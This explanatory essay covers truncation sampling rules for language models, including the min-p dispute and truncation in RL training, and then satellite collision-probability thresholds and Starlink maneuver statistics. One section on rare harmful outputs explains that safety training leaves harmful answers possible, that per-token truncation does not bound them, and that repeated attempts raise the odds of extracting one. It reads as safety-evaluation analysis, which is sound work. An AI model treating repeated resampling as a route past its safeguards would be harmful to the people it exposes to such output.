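Top-k keeps the same number of tokens in both contexts, so it removes 38% of the probability from the flat distribution. Top-p adapts better but still drops a token with a 9% probability from that distribution, because the five more probable tokens add up to 91%. Min-p keeps that token because its threshold for the flat distribution is only 2.4%. In the peaked distribution, the min-p threshold rises to 8.8%, which leaves only one token.

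Top-p never removes more than 1 − p of the total probability, much as a risk budget limits the combined probability of all failures. Min-p applies its threshold to each token separately and has no such limit. If the most likely token has a probability of 30% and another 35 tokens have 2% each, min-p with b = 0.1 removes all 35, or 70% of the probability. Probability discounting fails in the same way when someone describes one likely outcome as many improbable ones.

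Min-p's main advantage should appear at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that defines a rainbow and stops just before the word "light". That word has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At the higher temperature, top-p still allows poor continuations such as "moisture" and raises the probability of "light" only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", with probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%.

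### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues blame the gibberish on tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high. If such tokens have a total probability of 1% at every step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

A single badly chosen word can also spoil everything after it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) show this in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* with a simple model that predicts each word by counting which words followed the previous four in its training text. They mixed in some uniform probability so that any word could occur. Once the sampler drew a word that had never followed the previous four, the model had no counts for the new phrase and the text turned into nonsense.

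Holtzman and colleagues compared sampling methods by generating 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large and measuring the probability the model assigned to them. Text from beam search and top-k was more probable than human writing, and text sampled from the full distribution was less probable. Top-p came closest to the human level and also did best in an evaluation that combined human ratings with automatic measures.

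Newer models depend less on truncation, at least for stories. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. At T = 1, the average quality rating was 7.96 without truncation, 7.67 with top-p at 0.9 and 8.02 with min-p at 0.05. Truncation made a bigger difference on the school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K benchmark, where one wrong digit can ruin a calculation more easily than an odd word can ruin a story. At the same temperature, Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, solved 17.5% of the problems without truncation, 27.7% with top-p and 30.9% with min-p.

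### When a cutoff removes only errors

Hewitt and colleagues explain the tail by the way models learn. During training, a model's penalty for each word that occurs is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that word. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so it pays to put a little probability on everything. They therefore describe a model as a mixture:

P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

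Here Q spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. On this view, truncation tries to remove Q.

If λ is at least 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, Q adds at most about 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, to any word's probability. A word with a much higher probability must be a real possibility, but top-p can remove words with probabilities of up to 1 − p. For example, when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p at 0.95 removes every other next word, including the surnames of other people called Donald.

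Their own rule, η-sampling (eta), removes a word only if its probability is below both of two thresholds. One is a fixed number ε, such as 0.0009, and the other is √ε × e^(−h), where h is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. With 1,000 equally likely words, each has a probability of 0.001 and the second threshold is 0.00003, so all the words stay. Human raters found long documents written this way more plausible than those from earlier methods. In a later arithmetic test by Nguyen and colleagues, using Mistral 7B at T = 1, η-sampling did no better than top-p, scoring 27.0% against 27.7%.

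Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that if a model gives each token at least a fraction c of its true probability, discarding tokens to which the model gives a probability of 1 − c or less removes every token whose true probability is zero. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the minimum amounts add up to c, which leaves at most 1 − c for tokens that should have no probability.

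Truncation also removes valid tokens. With c = 0.9, the threshold is 10%. That would eliminate the last token of the flat distribution and, with a real vocabulary, most reasonable words in many contexts. A threshold of 0.0009 has this guarantee only if the model never understates any token's probability by more than 0.09% of its true value. Nobody knows c for a real model, and such precision seems implausible. The proof therefore gives a reason why truncation can work but doesn't justify the thresholds in use. Finlayson and colleagues also concede that the meaning of the "true" distribution of language isn't entirely clear.

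No threshold can remove a bad token and keep a good one when the model gives the bad token a higher probability. Finlayson and colleagues tried to identify such cases from the structure of the model's final layer, and their method beat thresholds in pilot tests with nearly deterministic sampling. It doesn't seem to have been widely adopted. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists about a dozen truncation rules in use, including top-k, top-p, min-p and η-sampling, but not this one.

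### Small cuts compound

Small cuts accumulate over a text, as small risks do over the steps of a robot's path. If a sampler removes 5% of the probability at each of 100 tokens, the texts it can still produce had a total probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, before the cuts. The sampler makes each of these texts about 170 times as likely and all others impossible. For top-p at 0.95, 0.6% is the worst case, because the rule removes at most 5% per token and often less.

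Many of the texts that truncation removes would have been nonsense, but others were only unusual. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people rated the diversity of stories generated at T = 1. The stories scored 7.1 out of 10 without truncation and 2.4 with top-p at 0.1, an extremely tight setting. In a separate set of stories, the scores were 7.7 without truncation and 7.0 with top-p at 0.9.

Khanbayov and Kurban measured how quickly two rules lead to different texts. Nearly every rule keeps the top part of the same ranked list of tokens, so at each step one rule's tokens include all of the other's. If the narrower rule keeps a total probability of Z₁ and the wider one Z₂, the two samplers can be set up to pick the same token except with probability 1 − Z₁/Z₂. In the peaked example, min-p and top-p would then pick different tokens 1 − 88/94 = 6.4% of the time.

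One experiment compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95 on 200 arithmetic problems, using a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The two samplers' texts diverged within 256 tokens in 73% of cases and within 1,024 tokens in 93.5%. Across eight pairs of samplers, however, accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. The cutoff therefore strongly affects the exact wording but has little effect on the share of correct answers, because many different texts lead to the same answer.

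### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues' paper on min-p was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. One of its tests gave Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark:

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 31.3% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
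| 2 | 20.1% | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 22.8% |

Min-p's scores fall far less as the temperature rises, but top-p scores best overall, at the lowest temperature. Each question has four options, so min-p's 22.8% at T = 3 is no better than the 25% expected from guessing. The score shows that the model still produces readable answers, which matters more for stories than for science questions.

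Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that Nguyen and colleagues had left out a third of the human ratings, those for stories without truncation. Nguyen and colleagues had also combined all their settings, including the one with top-p at 0.1, into a single statistical test. Schaeffer and colleagues instead made 12 separate comparisons using the looser settings. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive.

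This correction is strict, so the result doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. All 54 participants also judged the same three stories for each setting, so a story that happened to be unusually good or bad could affect every score, and no statistical test on the ratings can fix this.

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran the arithmetic benchmark on 18 models at 31 temperatures, which took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. They compared each method's best score after trying the same number of settings. According to a blog post by Schaeffer (2025), the choice of method made little difference for 15 models, and top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues suggested a different prompt format, and when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the runs with it, min-p did better on two of Google's Gemma models.

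Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that min-p was used in more than 54,000 GitHub repositories with a total of 1.1 million stars, a measure of popularity. They had counted search results for the name. In the revised paper, they instead point out that widely used programs for running open models, including Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, offer min-p, though this doesn't show how many people use it.

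They still maintain that min-p is better, citing a second human study and replications by other developers. A separate test in *Top-H Decoding* (2025) partly supports them. Fourteen doctoral students rated stories written by a smaller Llama model. At temperature 1, top-p and min-p scored almost the same. At temperature 2, min-p scored higher than top-p for creativity (6.0 against 3.6) but lower for coherence (6.6 against 7.6).

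The two sides' data mostly agree. Min-p helps at high temperatures, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that it sometimes may. But results at high temperatures are usually worse than at ordinary ones, where the choice of rule makes little measurable difference. Newer rules are also hard to tell apart. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), human judges preferred min-k in 75 of 200 comparisons and top-nσ in 67, with 58 ties. The difference is not significant. Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes 8 to 32 samples per question on three common benchmarks, and about 210 on the mathematics competition AIME 2025.

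### Truncation during training

Developers often train models on text that other models have produced. If a sampler removed improbable tokens while generating that text, those tokens never appear in it. Suppose a new model learns the truncated version of the peaked distribution exactly. The most likely token's probability rises from 88% to 88/94 = 93.6%, so top-p at 0.9 now removes the other token too, leaving the next model with only one. In the flat example, top-p removes nothing more after the first round. Repeating top-k or min-p has no further effect in either case, because rescaling changes neither the order of the tokens nor the ratios between their probabilities. Real models don't learn distributions exactly, so this calculation shows how narrowing could happen but doesn't predict its speed.

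Truncation causes a different problem in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the tokens in successful answers more likely. The model changes during training, so it learns from answers that an earlier version generated. The training program corrects for this with importance sampling, which divides each token's current probability by its probability when the sampler drew it.

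If the sampler truncates and the training program doesn't, the ratio is wrong even before the model has changed. In the flat example, top-p raises the first token's probability from 24% to 26.4%, so the ratio is 0.91 instead of 1. Similar errors multiply across the tokens of an answer. The sampler also gives the removed tokens zero probability, so reweighting its answers can't account for them.

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reports that this mismatch destabilizes training. Its "Keep Sampling Mask" records which tokens the sampler kept at each step and applies the same cut to the current model during training, so both sets of probabilities cover the same tokens. DeepSeek-AI prefers this to giving up truncation, because truncation keeps extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. It found that top-p with the mask helped the model keep to one language. *Stale but Stable*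 (2026) describes the same solution but uses a simpler one, turning truncation off while generating the training answers.

Improbable tokens can cause errors in training even without truncation. Companies generate answers with fast software and compute the training updates with more precise software, which gives slightly different probabilities. In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that if rounding changes each token's score by at most e, the logarithm of a token's probability p changes by at most about 2e × (1 − p). This limit is about 100 times higher for a very rare token than for one with a probability of 99%. The fast software also tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rare tokens it draws, because it is more likely to draw a token when rounding has raised its probability.

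Li and colleagues apply a very loose min-p cut in both programs, removing tokens whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's. The cut slightly biases the training objective, but they prove a limit on that bias and report stable training on mathematical problems.

### Rare harmful outputs

Developers train models to avoid harmful answers, but this usually makes such answers rare rather than impossible. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe this training as pushing unwanted responses into the tails of the distribution. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some requests produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. People query language models billions of times a day, so an answer with a one-in-a-billion chance on every query could appear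 daily.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Generating text and counting these outputs is impractical, since an output with probability 10⁻⁹ appears on average once in a billion samples. The paper describes a method that breaks the event into stages, each requiring a higher score for closeness to the harmful output. If there are nine stages and each has a 10% chance of being reached from the one before, the total probability is 10⁻⁹, but a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each stage's probability. Another method relies on assumptions about the model's internal activations. The paper finds that the activations have heavy tails, which mainly lead this method to overestimate the probability of rare events.

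Truncation doesn't limit the probability of a harmful answer, because it applies to one token at a time and the harm usually depends on the whole text. Suppose a harmful answer has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 50% given the ones before it. The whole answer has a probability of about one in a billion, but top-p or min-p would keep every token in it. If the sampler removes alternatives with a total probability of 5% at each step, the answer becomes 1/0.95³⁰, or 4.7, times as likely. Truncation makes a harmful answer impossible only if the answer contains a token below the cutoff, and a slightly different wording may avoid that token.

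Decoding settings can also affect how often a model refuses a request, so the results of a safety test under one setting may not hold under another. A user who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing that answer, the chance of getting it at least once in 10,000 attempts is 63%.

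## Satellite collision avoidance, a probability threshold in daily use

Satellite operators usually move a satellite when its chance of hitting something exceeds 1 in 10,000. Satellites in low orbit often pass close to debris and one another. Operators can't move for every close approach, because a maneuver uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and can go wrong. They compute a collision probability for each approach and do nothing if it is below their threshold.

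### From two positions to a probability

Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, describe the standard calculation, which dates from work for the Space Shuttle in the early 1990s:

1. Estimate where both objects will be at their closest approach, and how large the error in each position could be.
2. Subtract one position from the other to get the estimated miss distance, and combine the two errors.
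3. View the encounter along the direction of relative motion. The objects pass each other so quickly that only their sideways separation matters, which reduces the problem to two dimensions.
4. Add the radii of the two objects to get a combined radius, R. They collide if their true separation is less than R.
5. Assume that the combined error is Gaussian and calculate the probability that the true separation is less than R.

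Responses to a probability above the threshold vary. Oktenli (2026) notes in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* that several teams at the European Space Agency typically start preparing a maneuver when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, but they may still cancel it.

The result depends heavily on R. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability for Conjunction Analysis*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) examined 76,225 close approaches from NASA's records. The collision probability exceeded 1 in 10,000 for 0.42% of them with a radius suited to each mission, and for 0.66% with a standard radius of 20 metres.

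### How worse data can lower the probability

Suppose the combined error is the same in every direction, with a standard deviation of S, and the estimated miss distance is D. If S is much larger than R, the probability density hardly varies across the small circle in which the objects collide. The collision probability is then roughly the density there, e^(−D²/2S²)/(2πS²), multiplied by the circle's area, πR²:

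P ≈ (R²/2S²) × e^(−D²/2S²)

For a combined radius of 5 metres, this gives the following chances in a million. The usual threshold is 100 in a million.

| Position error, S | Estimated miss of 200 m | Estimated direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.7 | 4,988 |
| 100 m | 169 | 1,249 |
| 141 m | 230 | 625 |
| 300 m | 111 | 139 |
| 500 m | 46 | 50 |
| 1 km | 12.3 | 12.5 |

A larger error makes a 200-metre miss less certain, which at first raises the collision probability. But it also spreads the possible positions over a wider area, so less of the probability falls within the circle. The collision probability peaks at about 0.37 × (R/D)² when S is D/√2, then falls as S grows further, which is called probability dilution.

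If the best estimate is a direct hit, D is zero and the exact formula is 1 − e^(−R²/2S²). The probability drops below 1 in 10,000 once S exceeds about 71 combined radii, or 354 metres in this example. An operator with the usual threshold would then not move the satellite, even though the best estimate is a collision. Errors this large are common. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) reports that errors are usually hundreds of metres, and kilometres for predictions made more than a week ahead.

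Real errors are rarely circular, and Elkantassi and colleagues found many that were extremely elongated. For a direct hit, the probability then depends roughly on the product of the two errors, so an error of 1 km by 10 metres dilutes it about as much as a circular error of 100 metres.

### False confidence

Balch and colleagues asked how often a threshold would catch a collision that is really about to happen. Suppose two objects are exactly on course to meet. Tracking errors make the estimated miss distance D vary at random, and with circular Gaussian errors the factor e^(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With a threshold of α, the chance of missing the collision is therefore

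2α × (S/R)²

up to a maximum of 100%. These are the resulting chances of catching it:

| Error in combined radii | Threshold 4.4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 64.8% | 92% | 99.98% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 99.85% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

According to Balch and colleagues, a NASA group treated approaches above the first threshold as high-risk. SpaceX now uses the third. The share of collisions that any given threshold catches varies with the quality of the data.

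Balch and colleagues call the underlying problem false confidence, meaning that a method almost always gives a high probability to a particular false statement. Their theorem covers methods that describe a fixed but unknown quantity with a continuous probability distribution whose density has an upper limit. With any such method, some false statement will receive a probability of at least 99.9% in at least 99% of repeated measurements, and the same is true for any other percentages below 100%.

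The proof uses a tiny region around the true value. If a satellite's position along a line has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 100 metres, the region within 1 cm of its true position gets a probability of at most 0.008%. The false statement that the satellite is outside that region therefore always gets a probability of at least 99.992%.

Nobody would normally ask about such a region, and the theorem doesn't show that the problem affects any particular question. The evidence that it affects the question of whether two satellites will collide comes from the detection rates.

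The proposed remedy is to draw a region around each estimated position that contains the true position with a chosen confidence, and to act whenever the two regions overlap or come within R of each other. Regions extending four standard deviations each contain the true position 99.9% of the time. If the stated errors are right, at most 0.227% of impending collisions would then go unnoticed, however poor the data. If there is time, the operator can respond to an overlap by collecting more tracking data, which shrinks the regions, instead of maneuvering.

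The lead author's company had developed its own collision-risk algorithm, based partly on this research, and was keeping it secret. That is a reason to scrutinize the recommendation, but it doesn't affect the proof.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian, who uses probability to describe incomplete knowledge, can answer that the low probability is correct. Hejduk and colleagues compare the situation to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both are somewhere in it, they probably aren't side by side, because few of the possible arrangements put them next to each other. That low probability isn't evidence that they are far apart, and a better look might show that they are adjacent.

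On this view, poor data pull high and low probabilities together but don't make satellites look safer on average. In the table, an error of 1 km gives an estimated hit and an estimated 200-metre miss almost the same collision probability. If the probabilities are right, a million approaches at 1 in 100,000 each will produce about ten collisions, whether the probabilities are low because the data are good or because they are bad.

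Balch and colleagues reply that this requires a realistic starting distribution for the objects' positions that reflects how crowded the orbits are, and that nobody has such a distribution. The standard formula in effect assumes that true passes are spread evenly over an area much wider than the error. That assumption seems reasonable for a large collection of unrelated debris, but less so for satellites whose operators keep them apart.

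Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. With a 5-metre radius and a 500-metre error, the usual threshold catches no collisions, yet each approach it ignores has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being one. The probability alone also doesn't show how much another observation would help. At an error of 500 metres, a new measurement could raise the estimated probability a hundredfold or reduce it to almost zero, so tracking the object again may be more useful than moving the satellite.

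### The cost of acting on poor data

Hejduk and colleagues tested two stricter rules on about 11,000 approaches to twelve NASA satellites, recorded in 2017 and 2018. The first assumes that better tracking would shrink the error without changing the estimated miss distance, and uses the highest probability that could result. The second requires a region containing 95% of the combined uncertainty to stay clear of the collision circle. They counted how many diluted approaches would call for a maneuver:

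| Time before closest approach | Usual rule | Highest possible probability | Overlapping regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

The first rule roughly doubles the number of maneuvers for diluted approaches, and the second multiplies it by six to ten. Diluted approaches made up only 40–45% of the approaches that already called for a maneuver, so the first rule would multiply total maneuvers by about 1.6. The second would almost quadruple the total if it affected only diluted approaches.

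For circular errors, the first rule means maneuvering whenever the estimated miss is less than 61 combined radii, or 303 metres for a combined radius of 5 metres. With an error of 500 metres, that rule would catch only 17% of head-on collisions. The overlap rule would catch at least 95%, but would require a maneuver for every estimated miss within about 1.2 km. If passes are evenly spread, roughly one in 64,000 of those maneuvers would prevent a collision.

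Hejduk and colleagues recommend treating a diluted probability like any other. They argue that an operator should need evidence to justify a maneuver, since maneuvers carry risks such as a stuck thruster. They also note that Earth's orbits held about 500,000 pieces of debris of 1 cm or more, while the catalogue listed about 22,000 objects. They argue that the diluted cases add little to the risk operators already accept from the uncatalogued 95%.

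Balch and colleagues call this an "ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". The comparison with untracked debris is weak, because an unavoidable risk does not justify accepting one that a maneuver or another radar observation could remove. NASA's stronger argument concerns the number of maneuvers. A new radar was about to make the catalogue three to ten times larger, mostly by adding small, poorly tracked objects, and a sixfold increase in the response to such objects could leave a science satellite little time for its mission.

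The tests by Elkantassi and colleagues in 2025 point the same way. Their method asks how compatible the data are with a collision, and raises an alarm unless the compatibility falls below a chosen level. With circular errors, the measure is Φ(−(D − R)/S), so a level of 0.01% raises an alarm for any estimated miss within about 3.7 standard deviations. They applied it to data from about 12 hours before each approach, then repeated the calculation with all errors cut to a tenth:

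| Rule | Alarms with actual errors | Alarms with a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability of at least 1 in 10,000 | 315 | 197 |
| Compatibility of at least 0.01% | 11,576 | 1,791 |
| Compatibility of at least 10% | 5,246 | 584 |

At the 0.01% level, the method flagged every approach that the usual rule did, plus about 11,000 more. At the 10% level, it did not flag 79 of the 315 approaches that the usual rule flagged. Better tracking would remove about 85% of the alarms at the stricter level.

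The data contain no collisions, so nobody can say which rule was right when the rules disagreed. The stated level is also only approximate when errors are large. With circular errors much larger than the satellites, the 10% level would miss 44% of head-on collisions.

Another proposal, *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025), avoids dilution by replacing the ordinary collision probability with a score. The score is how often two objects that barely touch would produce an estimated miss at least as large as the observed one. An operator who ignores pairs scoring below 5% will miss at most 5% of collisions, however poor the data. But for an estimated miss of 200 metres with an error of 500 metres, the score is 92%, while the ordinary collision probability is 46 in a million. The score is useful for limiting missed collisions,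 but an operator who read it as the odds of a crash would greatly overestimate the danger.

### Starlink's threshold

SpaceX's Starlink network provides internet access from more than 10,000 satellites, which maneuver autonomously. In a July filing with the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) reported a collision probability threshold of 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter than the usual one, and additional criteria based on miss distance. The satellites made 207,152 maneuvers from December 2025 to May 2026. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of them, an annual rate of about 36 per satellite, and second-generation satellites made 142,015, an annual rate of about 46 per satellite.

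| Six months to | Threshold | Maneuvers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 6,873 |
| May 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,299 |
| May 2024 | 1 in a million | Nearly 50,000 |
| November 2024 | 1 in a million | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | Lowered during this period | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

The first row comes from an earlier filing by SpaceX (2022), and the figure for November 2024 comes from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). The table doesn't measure how much more dangerous orbit has become, because both the threshold and the fleet changed. *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (Pultarova, 2024) quotes space debris researcher Hugh Lewis's estimate that the old threshold would have led to only about 25,000 maneuvers in the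 six months to May 2024. *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* (De Selding, 2025) gives the same warning about the jump a year later.

The latest rise, of 39%, came without a change in the threshold. The fleet grew from over 9,000 satellites to over 10,000. Because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites, that growth would explain an increase of only about 23%. Other operators were also launching satellites during this period.

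With circular errors of 100 metres, a combined radius of 5 metres and evenly spread passes, making the threshold over 300 times stricter, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10 million, requires only 3.3 times as many maneuvers. It also reduces the share of head-on collisions missed from 8% to 0.02%. The benefit would be smaller with heavy-tailed errors, because it depends on the far tail of the error distribution.

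### One operator's data, another's fuel

SpaceX complains that many operators don't publish their satellites' predicted paths, or publish them too late to check. Some published paths are physically implausible, and others come with "overly optimistic covariances", which understate the error. In October, WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reported that SpaceX had counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that fell within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. Among operators whose maneuvering satellites Starlink encountered, only about half shared flight paths.

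These are one company's complaints about its competitors. Bela describes in the *South China Morning Post* how the Chinese side has also complained about safety.

If the other satellite's operator shares no data, the estimated error grows. In the same model, an increase from 100 metres to 1 km makes a Starlink satellite move about 45 times as often, and the operator that withheld the data bears none of that burden. An operator that uses the usual threshold wouldn't move at all at 1 km, because dilution keeps the probability below the threshold, so both satellites would stay at risk without either one moving. Such an operator can also save fuel by tracking less accurately, which gives it an incentive to avoid information, as a chance constraint can.

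Understating errors makes even a strict threshold much less reliable. If the real combined error is 200 metres but the published data imply 50 metres, the chance of catching a head-on collision falls from 99.9% to 46% at a threshold of 3 in 10 million, and from 68% to 22% at 1 in 10,000. An operator that wanted others to keep out of its way could exaggerate its errors instead. The filing doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately.

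SpaceX does most of the moving. One Chinese satellite led to 1,809 of its maneuvers in six months. Outside special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. SpaceX says it moves whenever it can't reach the other operator, which is safe for both but leaves that operator little reason to answer. Some operators also prefer not to deal with a private company, and a United Nations office has acted as go-between in several cases, as de Selding (2026) reports in *SpaceX: 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months*.

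When another operator's satellites cross Starlink's orbits, SpaceX and that operator agree on who will move to avoid a collision. The other operator is responsible until shortly before the close approach, when SpaceX takes over. This leaves time for a second maneuver if the first fails or only partly works.

Each maneuver also makes other operators' predictions less accurate. Pultarova cites a study by the Commercial Space Operations Center finding that a satellite can be up to 40 km from its forecast position for several days after a maneuver. Oktenli warns that automated fleets could trigger each other's maneuvers, because each maneuver can invalidate another fleet's forecast, and proposes giving automatic systems less freedom to act when their data are old or their models disagree. This would help prevent needless maneuvers, but because Starlink has many uncooperative neighbours, it would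 probably often require a human decision when time is short.

### Small risks across a large fleet

A threshold limits the risk of each ignored approach but not the number of ignored approaches. If a fleet ignores a million approaches, each with a 1 in 10 million probability of collision, it can expect 0.1 collisions, and its chance of at least one is about 9.5%. With ten million such approaches, it can expect one collision, even though each approach is below SpaceX's threshold. To keep the fleet's total risk within 1% over a million ignored approaches, their average probability of collision would have to be at most 1 in 100 million.

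Maneuvers also leave some risk. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Pultarova (2026) quotes Lewis as saying that a maneuver reduces the collision probability to about one in a million. Lewis expects Starlink to reach a total of a million maneuvers as early as June 2027, which would add up to one expected collision. That may be too pessimistic, because satellites that maneuver when the probability reaches 3 in 10 million presumably aim for a lower probability afterwards. Even if each maneuver left a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, a million of them would add up to 0.3 expected collisions.

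A fixed threshold can still be the right rule for an operator that minimizes expected cost. If a maneuver costs c and a collision costs L, maneuvering is worthwhile when the collision probability exceeds c/L. If a collision costs $100 million, SpaceX's threshold suits a maneuver that costs $30, and the usual threshold suits one that costs $10,000. Under this rule, the total risk grows with the fleet, but reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

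This works only if L includes everyone's losses. Debris from a collision threatens every satellite nearby, so an operator that counts only the loss of its own satellite sets its threshold too high. A regulator or insurer cannot tell from the threshold alone whether the operator has counted other parties' losses.

### What the maneuver counts can't show

SpaceX reported in its 2022 filing that its 6,873 maneuvers "resulted in no collisions", but nobody can observe how many collisions would have happened without them. In the model with a 5-metre radius, a threshold of 3 in 10 million and an error of 100 metres, about one maneuver in 6,700 prevents a collision. With an error of 1 km, about one in 300,000 does. The 207,152 maneuvers in the latest filing could therefore have prevented about 31 collisions if the error was 100 metres, or fewer than one if it was 1 km.

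A record without collisions is also weak evidence that the remaining risk is as low as intended. Starlink made about 356,000 maneuvers in the year to May 2026. If a year with that many maneuvers passed without a collision, it would show with 95% confidence only that the risk left after each maneuver was below about 8 in a million. Confirming a risk below 3 in 10 million would take about 28 such years, with the same satellites, nearby objects and software throughout.

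Operators can check their predictions without waiting for a collision. Tracking after each approach shows more accurately where the two objects passed, so an operator can count how often the true separation fell within the stated error. Operators can also use near misses to estimate how many collisions to expect. If passes are evenly spread, those within 100 metres should be 400 times as common as those within 5 metres, so dividing the number within 100 metres by 400 gives the expected number of collisions, assuming objects collide when they pass within 5 metres. Both checks need accurate positions from the other operator.
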